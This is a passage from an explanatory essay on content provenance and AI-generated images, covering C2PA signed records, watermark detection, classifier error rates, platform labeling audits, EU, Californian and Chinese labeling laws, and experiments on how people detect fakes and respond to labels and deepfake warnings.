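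1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture. They may give the time, the camera model and the fact that a sensor captured the picture.
2. It computes a *hash* of the picture, a number of fixed length that depends on every byte. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one. The software stores the hash as a further assertion.
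3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a *private key*, a secret number stored in the camera. Anybody can check the signature with the matching *public key*, but producing it takes the private key.
5. It attaches a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to a particular company, here the camera's manufacturer.

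The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which the camera stores in the file. A time-stamping service can add its own signed time, so people can check years later whether the certificate was valid when the camera used it.

The record needs all these layers because a forger could alter any one of them to hide an edit. Suppose someone later raises the water in the picture. The new pixels no longer match the hash in the record. If the forger replaces the hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature fails. The forger could still produce a valid signature by signing the new claim with a different key. A *trust list* is meant to catch this. The viewer's software checks whether the certificate leads back to an authority on the list, and gives a warning if it doesn't. C2PA (2025) runs a conformance programme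 with one such list for signers and another for time-stamping services.

The mathematics can therefore show that a particular key signed a particular claim, but the people who draw up the list of trusted signers decide whether the key's owner deserves trust.

### An editor adds a second record

The photographer sends the file to a newspaper. A picture editor opens it in a program that also supports the standard, crops out a street sign and has a generator fill in more water. The program checks the camera's record, then writes a new one that lists the crop and the fill, marks the fill as AI-generated, and has its own hash and signature. The original photograph becomes an *ingredient* of the new picture, and its record stays in the file. If the editor had combined several photographs, the file would contain the history of each, a structure C2PA compares to a family tree.

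A newspaper reader can check the newest record against the pixels on the screen, but can't check the camera's record this way because the file doesn't normally include the original photograph. The reader has only the editing program's report that the photograph and record matched when the editor imported them. A reader who wants to know what the camera captured therefore also has to trust the company that makes the editing program.

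The history can also have gaps. If the photographer had first cropped the picture in an old program that ignores the standard, the camera's hash would no longer match, and no assertion would mention the crop. According to C2PA, the next program to sign the file implicitly vouches for the unrecorded change, so people can still trust the picture based on that signature. This seems generous, because even though the signer vouches for the picture as it arrived, a reader still can't learn whether the missing step removed a strip of sky or a person.

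Finally, the newspaper posts the picture on a social media platform. The platform can read the record, show a label based on it and pass the record on with the file. But platforms often resize and compress uploads, and a program that doesn't follow the standard may save the new copy without its record.

### What remains when the record is gone

People can also remove a record on purpose. Either way, the picture looks the same as before, and the file may not show that it ever had a record. A missing record could mean that the photographer used an old camera, that a platform dropped the data, or that someone wanted to hide an edit.

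To deal with this, C2PA offers durable Content Credentials. A company keeps a copy of the record in online storage, and people can find it from the picture alone by using a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark contains a reference to the copy. The *fingerprint* is a short numerical summary of how the picture looks, which hardly changes when someone compresses the file. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint can match two slightly different pictures, so it can help find a record but can't prove that nobody has altered the pixels. Both methods work only if somebody continues to store the copy.

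C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe." It says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which pictures with records always earn more trust, but such a system may be hard to avoid. If nearly every news photograph had a record, an editor would be right to ask why one didn't, and the burden of explaining would fall on people with old phones as well as on forgers.

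### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a set of statements about a file and that nobody has changed those statements since. If the hash matches, nobody has changed the picture either. This is very useful to a newspaper whose logo often appears on fake front pages, because readers can check which pictures it published.

Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), an extension to the standard, explains that the signer is usually the vendor of the hardware or software, not the photographer. The extension lets a person add a separate assertion that proves control of a digital identity and states their role in making the picture. Without it, the record shows that one of a manufacturer's cameras took the photograph, but not who held the camera.

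A signature can't make a statement true, and C2PA says a record doesn't tell anyone whether the content is "true, accurate or factual". A photographer may have paid two people to wade down the street looking desperate, and the camera would still correctly record that it captured them. The same applies to a camera pointed at a screen. When the Reddit user photographed a blurred moon on a monitor with a Samsung phone, a signed record could have given the right phone and minute without showing that the moon was only an image on a screen. Some cameras also record distance, which would help in that case, but no sensor can detect that the people in the water are actors.

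C2PA's explainer says that software will mark verified content with a badge or icon signalling that the picture and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Its glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that people can verify as free from tampering, which is much less than most readers would understand by the word. Readers can therefore easily take the badge to mean that the pictured event happened. They would then be trusting the record in the way Flusser warned against trusting photographs.

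Even so, a trustworthy record from a camera can give a stranger a reason to believe that the picture is a photograph. Barthes and Walton took such a reason for granted.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the attached record doesn't. The simplest kind is easy to describe. The maker of a generator draws up a secret pattern $w$ with one entry for each colour value in the picture, each entry being +1 or −1 at random. The generator adds the pattern to the finished picture, so that every value goes up or down by one step out of 256, which nobody would notice. The detector then computes

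$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(x_i-m)$$

Here $x_i$ are the picture's colour values, $m$ is their average and $n$ is how many there are. $S$ is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out.

If the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 picture typically differ from the average by 50, chance moves $S$ by only about $50/\sqrt{786{,}432}=0.056$. The mark moves it by about 18 times as much. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore almost never flag an unmarked picture, and could still detect a mark that had been considerably weakened. Current systems generally use trained networks instead of a fixed pattern, because the mark has to survive compression and cropping. Google's SynthID, for example, uses one network to add the mark and another to detect it. Such systems still depend on a threshold, and lowering it catches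 more marked pictures but also causes more false alarms.

Companies keep their watermark patterns secret because anyone who knew a pattern could add it to a real photograph and make the photograph look generated. Each company's detector therefore finds only that company's mark. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, notes that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to one company's system after another. If Google's detector finds no mark, the picture could still have come from OpenAI's model or from a model that adds no mark.

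Watermarks can also fade when people edit or re-save a picture, and determined people can remove them. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which is voluntary and accompanies the EU's AI Act, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique is enough for pictures that can circulate online. Companies that sign the code must therefore use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and offer a detector, usually free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, for instance through a public signpost in the picture that directs software to the right detector.

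In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for such detectors. It found them for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can check a picture without anyone's cooperation. Its developers train it on pictures from cameras and from generators, and it learns statistical differences between them, such as unusual patterns of fine noise. No one planted these traces, and a new generator may leave different ones. Bontcheva and colleagues write that such forensic methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. Companies may offer them as an extra and restrict them to experts.

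Published error rates are scarce. In May 2024, OpenAI reported internal tests of an early classifier for pictures from its generator DALL·E 3. The classifier recognised about 98 per cent of them and flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of pictures that no AI had made. It flagged only about 5 to 10 per cent of pictures from other companies' models, so a negative result was weak evidence that a picture was not AI-generated unless the user already suspected DALL·E 3.

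These rates sound excellent, but what a flag is worth depends on how many generated pictures there are among those the user checks. If that share is $g$, and every generated picture comes from DALL·E 3, then the probability that a flagged picture is generated is

$$P(\text{generated}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.98\,g}{0.98\,g+0.005\,(1-g)}$$

The next table is based on a hypothetical check of 100,000 pictures using a classifier that performs exactly this well, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent.

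| Share that is generated | Generated pictures flagged | Real pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 250 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 980 | 495 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 500 | 16% |

In an archive where one picture in a thousand is generated, five out of six flagged pictures would be real photographs, even though the classifier has not changed. An editor who checks only pictures that already look suspicious is closer to the top row, where a larger share of the pictures are generated. A classifier may therefore serve a newsroom well and still do harm if a platform runs it on every upload.

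The EU code requires companies to measure their error rates on varied samples, including content that their own systems didn't make. It sets no maximum rate, and companies have to hand over compliance documents only when the authorities ask. The human-rights organisation WITNESS had asked the drafters to make summaries of the test results public. Without such figures, a member of the public who gets a positive result can't fill in the formula.

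### How often platforms show a label

Most people will never use a detector, so they depend largely on platforms to read the marks and show a label. Indicator has twice tested whether platforms do this. For the first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about 33 per cent.

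Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second audit, from March 2026. It tested the same five platforms, all of which had promised to label synthetic content, with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67 per cent each. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

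Some of the failures began before the upload. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai, so other platforms had no record to read. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. The same platform could therefore look reliable or careless depending on the generator used, and the device used for the upload also made a difference.

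The audits used only well-known generators whose makers had promised to cooperate, and nobody tried to hide where the pictures came from. The rates are probably lower for pictures made by people who want to deceive. Because every item was synthetic, the audits couldn't show how often platforms put an AI label on a real photograph.

That second kind of error appeared on Instagram in 2026. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, describes users who found the label "AI Content" on photographs they had edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, while generated pictures went unlabeled. The cause was unclear, but Meta's system may have been reacting to metadata that the editing tools had left in the files. Any such metadata could have been accurate, since a background remover may well use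 a trained model to decide which pixels to delete. But the label doesn't distinguish this kind of editing from generating a scene.

The summary concludes that the two kinds of error leave Instagram worse off than it would be with no labels. Users' complaints can't establish that, because they don't show how many labels were right. They do show that a platform can spoil a good record by simplifying it too much.

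The full record might help, but few people seem to look beyond the label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, people saw the label on over 360 million items on Facebook alone during 29 days in October 2024. Across all of Meta's apps, users interacted with the label on nearly 6 million items, fewer than one for every sixty seen on Facebook. Experiments have studied the separate question of how people judge a picture after seeing a label.

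### What the law required by December 2026

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires *providers*, the companies that bring generators to market, to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. *Deployers*, the businesses and professionals who use the generators, must tell viewers about deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. The definition of a deepfake covers objects, places and events as well as people, so a realistic picture of a flood that never happened could qualify.

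These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An amending law in July caused some confusion about the date by postponing another part of the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the postponement, to 2 December 2027, applies to the rules for high-risk AI systems and not to Article 50.

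The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code of practice as a way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that their measures are adequate.

Someone who generates the picture of the flooded street at home and posts it for fun is not a deployer under the Act, which excludes personal use. If they run the model on their own computer, there may also be no company able to enforce the marking. WITNESS had urged the drafters of the code to keep a requirement that developers build marking into models with public weights, but the final code only encourages developers to build in watermarks.

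California's AI Transparency Act also came into operation on 2 August 2026. Senate Bill 1000, which amended it with immediate effect on 30 September and whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, requires every provider of a publicly accessible generator to put a hidden disclosure into its images, video and audio where this is technically feasible. The disclosure has to give:

- the name of the provider
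- the name and version of the system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. The amendment removed a threshold of a million monthly users, so small companies now have the same duties as large ones. The law also no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label, which makes the tool more important.

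California exempts minor modifications, including cropping. An AI tool that only crops the street sign out of the flood picture therefore doesn't have to leave a mark, even though viewers may not notice without the sign that the picture shows another town. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, large platforms must start detecting standard provenance data on 1 January 2027. From 2028, new cameras and phones must offer users the option of a hidden disclosure.

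China acted earlier and went further. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels as well as identifiers in the file's metadata. Downloaded copies of synthetic content that needs a visible label must have the label too. Platforms have to check for the identifiers. They must describe a file as synthetic if the metadata identify it as synthetic, as possibly synthetic if only the uploader says it is, and as suspected of being synthetic if the platform itself has found traces. This reflects the strength of the evidence better than a single label would. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that large companies such as DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu introduced labels or detection tools to comply, but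 this doesn't show how often the labels are right.

### Could the record expose the photographer?

A record that helps a court trust a video of police violence may also help the police find whoever filmed it. Time, place and camera model can narrow the search even if the file contains no name. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (April 2026), WITNESS objected that the draft had privacy rules for watermarks and logs but none for signed metadata, which would be the most widely used method. It argued that lawyers disagree about what counts as personal data in such a record, and that countries without a strong data protection law might copy the code and its gaps.

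WITNESS asked the drafters to separate information about tools, models and editing steps from information that leads back to a person. It wanted the first kind to be compulsory and the second to be left out by default. It also wanted people to be able to have their details deleted without losing the rest of the record. The draft had made the whole history optional, which WITNESS thought gave up transparency to solve a privacy problem that only part of the data causes.

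C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't require anyone's identity, and that people can redact a record. In one of its examples, a human-rights organisation removes the information about the person who filmed a protest, and the footage can still be verified. The final EU code also moved closer to WITNESS's position. It encourages companies to provide richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information, and to store any personal details separately if they are strictly necessary or the user wants them. But including the history of tools and edits is still optional, and the code has no explicit right to redaction like the one WITNESS proposed.

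California comes closer to the distinction WITNESS wanted. Verification tools there must show data about the system, and may show personal information only if the person has expressly agreed. The person must first be told that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation.

The distinction is sound but hard to maintain. California also requires a unique identifier for every generated file. A stranger can't tell whose file it is from the identifier, but a company that keeps records of its users' activity could probably use it to find the account. By its own terms, the EU code creates no general duty to log or retain prompts. This protects users, but it may also make it impossible to reconstruct later what a user asked for.

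### What a record normally leaves out

A good record of the newspaper's picture of the flooded street can show when the camera captured it, that someone cropped it and that a generator added water. Companies can record each step automatically as it happens. In Europe, the record doesn't even have to name the generator, because the code requires only a statement that AI generated or manipulated the picture.

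The record of a generated picture normally omits what the model was trained on, including whose photographs were used. If the record names the model and its version, a reader could at least use them to find the summary of training data that EU law requires. Even a company willing to disclose its sources usually couldn't identify the ones behind a particular picture. C2PA does let photographers state in a photograph's record whether others may train AI on it.

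Hidden instructions are different, because the company knows them. C2PA lets anyone add their own assertions, so a provider could include both the prompt the user typed and the version that reached the model. Neither the EU code nor California's list includes this, and users might object to having their prompts attached to the file. If one of Gemini's pictures of German soldiers had come with everything on California's list, the record would have included Google's name, the version of the system and the time it made the picture, but not the words that the system apparently added to the prompt.

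## Can viewers tell what they are looking at, and do labels help?

Without a label or a provenance record, people can tell generated pictures from real ones somewhat better than by guessing, but not reliably. In most recent experiments they are right 60 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Labelling a picture as AI-made lowers belief in what it shows, usually by a little. Labels can also make people trust unlabelled pictures more than they should.

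The older results were worse. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers on how well people recognise deepfakes, a loose term for generated or manipulated media that look real. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent. That range includes 50 per cent, so people might have been guessing.

Microsoft ran a much larger test as an online game. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 287,000 judgements that some 12,500 players made in early August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn at random from about 350 real photographs and 700 generated images. Most of the generated images came from diffusion models such as DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Players were right 62 per cent of the time. They did best with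 pictures of people and worst with landscapes.

The researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard images, so the result applies to their collection and not to any particular generator. Players were fooled more than half the time by two kinds of image: faces from generative adversarial networks (an older type of generator) and photographs in which Stable Diffusion XL had replaced a single object. A photograph of a real street with generated water would belong with the second kind, since most of its pixels would come from a camera.

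Only three pictures in the game fooled more than 80 per cent of players, and all three were real photographs. The hardest shows US troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen because of the fast shutter. Only 12.6 per cent of players recognised it as real. Roca and colleagues think people have come to associate AI with a polished, studio-like look, which would explain why so many players misjudged a dramatic photograph with unusual light.

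Some studies have found higher accuracy. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 people judged portraits, full-figure shots and group scenes. They correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated pictures and 74 per cent of the real ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), young adults correctly identified about 85 per cent of both the generated and the real portraits. But the generated portraits came from GPT-4o and Imagen 3, which newer generators have surpassed, and people may be especially good at noticing flaws in faces.

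### Newer generators

The most informative recent test for still pictures is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026). The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of cracked screens, spoiled food and dented cars. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six generators made a picture from each description. Then 136 adults without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures. They were right 64.8 per cent of the time, excluding the 5 per cent of answers that were "unsure".

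The average conceals a big difference between generators. People recognised 93 per cent of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83 per cent of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 51 per cent from Flux-2-Max and 48.5 per cent from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues call the last two results indistinguishable from chance. That is slightly too pessimistic, because people also called 35.8 per cent of the real photographs synthetic. They were therefore still more likely to say "synthetic" about one of Gemini's pictures than about a real one. Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to prefer one answer, measures the ability as

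$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated pictures that people call generated, and $F$ is the share of real pictures they call generated. The function $z$ turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so that $z(0.5)=0$. Somebody who can't tell generated pictures from real ones has a $d'$ of 0. With these figures, $d'$ is about 0.33 for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 1.84 for Qwen-Image-Plus. In a test with equal numbers of real photographs and Gemini pictures, people would give the right answer about 56 per cent of the time.

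The fastest fifth of the answers were right 72 per cent of the time, while the slowest fifth, which typically took two minutes, were right 61 per cent. Hard pictures probably take longer, so this doesn't show that careful inspection causes mistakes. People had some idea of when they were right, since 82 per cent of the answers they gave with the highest confidence were correct.

The results for video are similar. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each, half of them real and half from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The clips showed everyday scenes related to health, the environment and entertainment. Participants were right 62.5 per cent of the time, with no overall bias towards answering "real" or "AI-generated". Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found an average accuracy of 60 per cent with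 clips from three sets of tools, including Veo 3. Xue and colleagues report that accuracy in that study was only 43 per cent for videos made from a text prompt alone.

News footage is probably the most important case, but the evidence is thinner. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers watched real and generated videos of crises. They recognised 60.3 per cent of the generated videos overall, but only 45.1 per cent of those from Kling and 40.7 per cent from Seedance 2.0. Twenty reviewers are too few to generalise from, but the large differences between generators are consistent with what Tan and colleagues found for photographs.

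Xue and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected to do. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the top quarter expected 64 and got 82. Many people in the bottom quarter may have been unlucky rather than unaware of their limits, because the test had only 18 clips. If everyone had the same ability, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in the scores, and the actual standard deviation was 14.

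### Two kinds of mistake

A viewer who takes a generated picture for real, an error called a *miss*, may believe in a flood that never happened. The opposite error, taking a real picture for generated, is a *false alarm* and may lead a viewer to dismiss a real flood. The table gives the rates of both errors for the tests described above.

| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits, full figures and groups, 50,444 people | 24% | 26% |
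| Microsoft's game | 37% | about 40% |
| Portraits from GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 15% | 14% |
| Photographs for small disputes, six generators | 35% | 36% |
| Everyday videos | 38% | 37% |
| Crisis videos (reviewers could answer "uncertain") | 34% | 23% |

Misses are very likely growing. People miss far more pictures from the strongest generators than from the weaker ones in the same experiment, and the strong ones keep replacing the weak ones. It is much less clear whether false alarms are growing. The rates in the table range from 14 to 40 per cent, but they come from different photographs and different people, so they don't form a trend. Better generators don't change real photographs, so false alarms can increase only if viewers become more suspicious or change what they look for.

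False alarms also depend on the subject. Tan and colleagues found that people mistook 51 per cent of real receipts for generated ones, but only 31 per cent of real photographs of damaged electronics. They missed fewer of the generated receipts (29 per cent) than of the generated electronics pictures (43 per cent). Early generators were bad at text, which may have taught people to distrust pictures full of small print.

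Training can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe an earlier experiment in which training made people nearly 20 points better at recognising generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Their own half-hour course for 32 US intelligence analysts covered the typical flaws of generated pictures and what generators usually cannot do. Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72 per cent, mostly because the analysts recognised more real photographs as real. They improved by 14 points on those photographs, though with so few analysts the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28. The course dates from 2024, and newer generators may no longer make the mistakes it taught analysts to look for.

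### What happens when some pictures have labels

An AI label identifies a picture as AI-generated, but people may take it as a judgment on whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true, and half the posts had AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI-generated images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

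The labels did help people reject false claims that came with generated pictures. They rejected 84.9 per cent of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to doubt true claims illustrated with generated pictures. They trusted unlabelled pictures somewhat more, without good reason, and were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, which mostly had no label.

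All of these effects were small. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a $d'$ of 0.41 compared with 0.47. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them, was 0.05. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The design also made labels less useful than they might be elsewhere, because exactly half of the posts with generated pictures made true claims. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims. Treating the label as a warning would work better in a feed where generated pictures mostly illustrate falsehoods.

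A label can instead warn that a post may be misleading. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment that compared such warnings with labels about how AI had made the content. Both lowered belief in misleading posts, but the AI labels had little effect on people's intention to engage with them. Someone has to check the post's claim before adding a warning, and a watermark detector can't do that.

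Disclosing the use of AI may also make viewers trust honest publishers less. *Unspectacular Feed* mentions 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. In another study, readers trusted a news organisation less if it used a generated image instead of a photograph. They reacted better if it said the reason was to protect someone's privacy than if it said the reason was cost. If disclosure reduces trust, publishers have a reason not to disclose harmless uses of AI.

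### Viewers who know that a video is fake

Labels could still fail if people notice and believe them but keep relying on what they saw. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this with a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. For the deepfake version, the researchers replaced the actor's face with another actor's. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

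Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, some first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings, followed in brackets by the share of people who called Carter guilty because of the video.

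| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 (86.5%) | 2.18 (89.7%) |
| General | 0.73 (62.5%) | 1.49 (82.1%) |
| Specific | 0.62 (47.1%) | 1.29 (65.8%) |

The control group's average rating was −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning removed roughly 60 per cent of the video's effect, leaving a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.60).

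The video influenced many people even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average rating was still 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group, and 28 of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. A third experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Half of the people who knew it was fake still believed the confession because of the video.

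A better objection is that Carter doesn't exist, so some participants may have answered as people do when they call a film villain guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read several statements about a hit-and-run accident before some of them saw a deepfake witness accuse a politician. Warnings again reduced the video's influence without removing it. The warnings explained about 13 per cent of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second, after allowing for the other factors.

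Spearing and colleagues showed that the effect is repeatable, but the objection still applies because their accident and politician were fictional too. They also warned readers only that the content was "likely to be false", so a cautious reader could reasonably have stayed a little suspicious of the politician, particularly with no other suspect in the story.

The general warning had a drawback that is easier to establish. It lowered the guilt rating for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49 (*d* = 0.60), although it didn't make people significantly more likely to call that video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether. That seems sensible, at least when the warning doesn't give viewers a way to tell which videos to doubt.

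### When does calling evidence fake work?

A politician caught on camera doing something embarrassing can now claim that AI made the recording. Researchers call the benefit of such a false denial the *liar's dividend*. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals from text or video, then read responses the researchers had invented for the politicians. Some responses played on uncertainty about what is true, while others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

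Both strategies increased support for the politician when the scandal came as a written report, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. But the dividend largely did not appear when people had seen a video. Schiff and colleagues also report, in the working-paper version, that the false claims did not lower general trust in the media. In another experiment, they found that a fact-check could remove the politician's gain.

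The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date, because the working paper appeared in 2023, before generators could produce videos like those in the newer detection tests. Viewers might now find plausible a denial that would have sounded desperate then, and only repeating the experiment with current audiences could settle whether they do.

Clark and Lewandowsky's results with a real video suggest that a platform that wrongly labels real footage as fake may help a liar more than the liar's own denial would. When a warning falsely described the recording of Carter as a deepfake, the share of people who called him guilty because of it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. The warning seemed to come from the social media platform, not from Carter. In the experiment with the influencer, a false warning had a smaller effect on the ratings (*d* = 0.29), which could have been due to chance.

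### A damaged bridge in Lancaster

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a picture on social media that showed Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster severely damaged. The bridge carries the west coast main line. Kamali and colleagues describe the picture as AI-generated and report that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains until inspectors could check the bridge. The false alarm delayed 32 services.

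Network Rail learned of the picture at about half past midnight and reopened the line at around two in the morning. The bridge was undamaged, and a BBC reporter later photographed it. Another BBC journalist gave the picture to an AI chatbot, which pointed out places that might have been manipulated. This one success is weak evidence that chatbots can reliably detect generated images. In Tan and colleagues' test, four leading AI models never labelled a real photograph as fake, but they recognised on average only 6 per cent of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as AI-generated.

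The inspection was the decisive check. An inspector on the bridge could see that it was sound without knowing whether the damage in the picture came from a generator or from someone skilled with Photoshop. Most people who see a news picture can't send an inspector, but they can look for other evidence outside the picture.

One way to check a picture is to search for earlier copies. If somebody posts an old photograph of a collapsed bridge as if it were new, a reverse image search may find the original with its date and place. A newly generated picture has no original, although the search may turn up a photograph its maker used as a starting point. Finding nothing therefore doesn't show that the picture is genuine.

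Comparing the picture with maps and older photographs can show whether it has the right number of spans and the right buildings on the bank. This would expose a bridge that a generator had invented. But someone could give a generator a real photograph of Carlisle Bridge and ask it to add damage. The picture would then show the correct location even though the damage was false.

Other witnesses are harder to fake. If a bridge on a main railway line partly collapsed, train drivers and residents would soon report it, and people would photograph it from other angles. If only one picture exists several hours later, that is a good reason to doubt it. The lack of other pictures is a much weaker reason for doubt shortly after midnight, when few people are about and may not have had time to take one.

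Network Rail had good reason to stop the trains even if the picture was probably false, because stopping a few trains at night does far less harm than sending one onto a broken bridge. Its decision therefore doesn't show that its staff trusted the picture, and the person who posted it could disrupt the railway without convincing anybody.

Checking by context works well for a bridge, which is public and stays where it is, but badly for a private object. Tan and colleagues mention customers who allegedly claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, while the shopping platforms said they couldn't tell whether AI had altered the pictures. Nobody else saw the goods, and by the time anyone investigates, the customer can say they have been thrown away.

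Searching online can also backfire. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people who checked false stories this way sometimes became more inclined to believe them. Working with others may be safer. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious media together. According to the paper, experiments typically give people a fixed set of items and ask them for a judgement. On a forum, someone may recognise a bridge in the picture or live near it.

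### Do people trust pictures as they trust their eyes?

The detection experiments can't test Flusser's claim that people trust technical images as they trust their own eyes, because asking whether a picture is real invites suspicion. In several of them, people rejected more than a third of the real pictures, and in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants began by calling 63 per cent of the images fake. Flusser was describing people who leaf through a newspaper without being asked whether its pictures are real.

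The warning experiments come closer to his claim, because many viewers kept relying on a video after they had accepted that it was fake. This may have little to do with images, though. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with the same misinformation as text and as synthetic audio, with 443 participants. The videos gave some people false memories of invented scandals and in some cases reduced intentions to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

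The best support for Flusser comes from the experiments on the liar's dividend, in which denials worked against written reports but hardly at all against video. People seemed to give recordings special authority, at least before convincing generated video became common. Flusser's broader claim, that people see nothing in a technical image to question, doesn't fit viewers who now search pictures for signs of AI.

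These viewers do trust their eyes, but they use them to examine the picture. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, 30 of the 50 people who had read that the AI-generated video was a deepfake agreed that it was. When they explained why, only 6 of the 30 mentioned the warning, while 24 pointed to something in the video. Microsoft's players examined the photograph from Afghanistan in much the same way, and nearly nine out of ten concluded that a real helicopter was fake.

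## Does it matter whether a picture is genuine?

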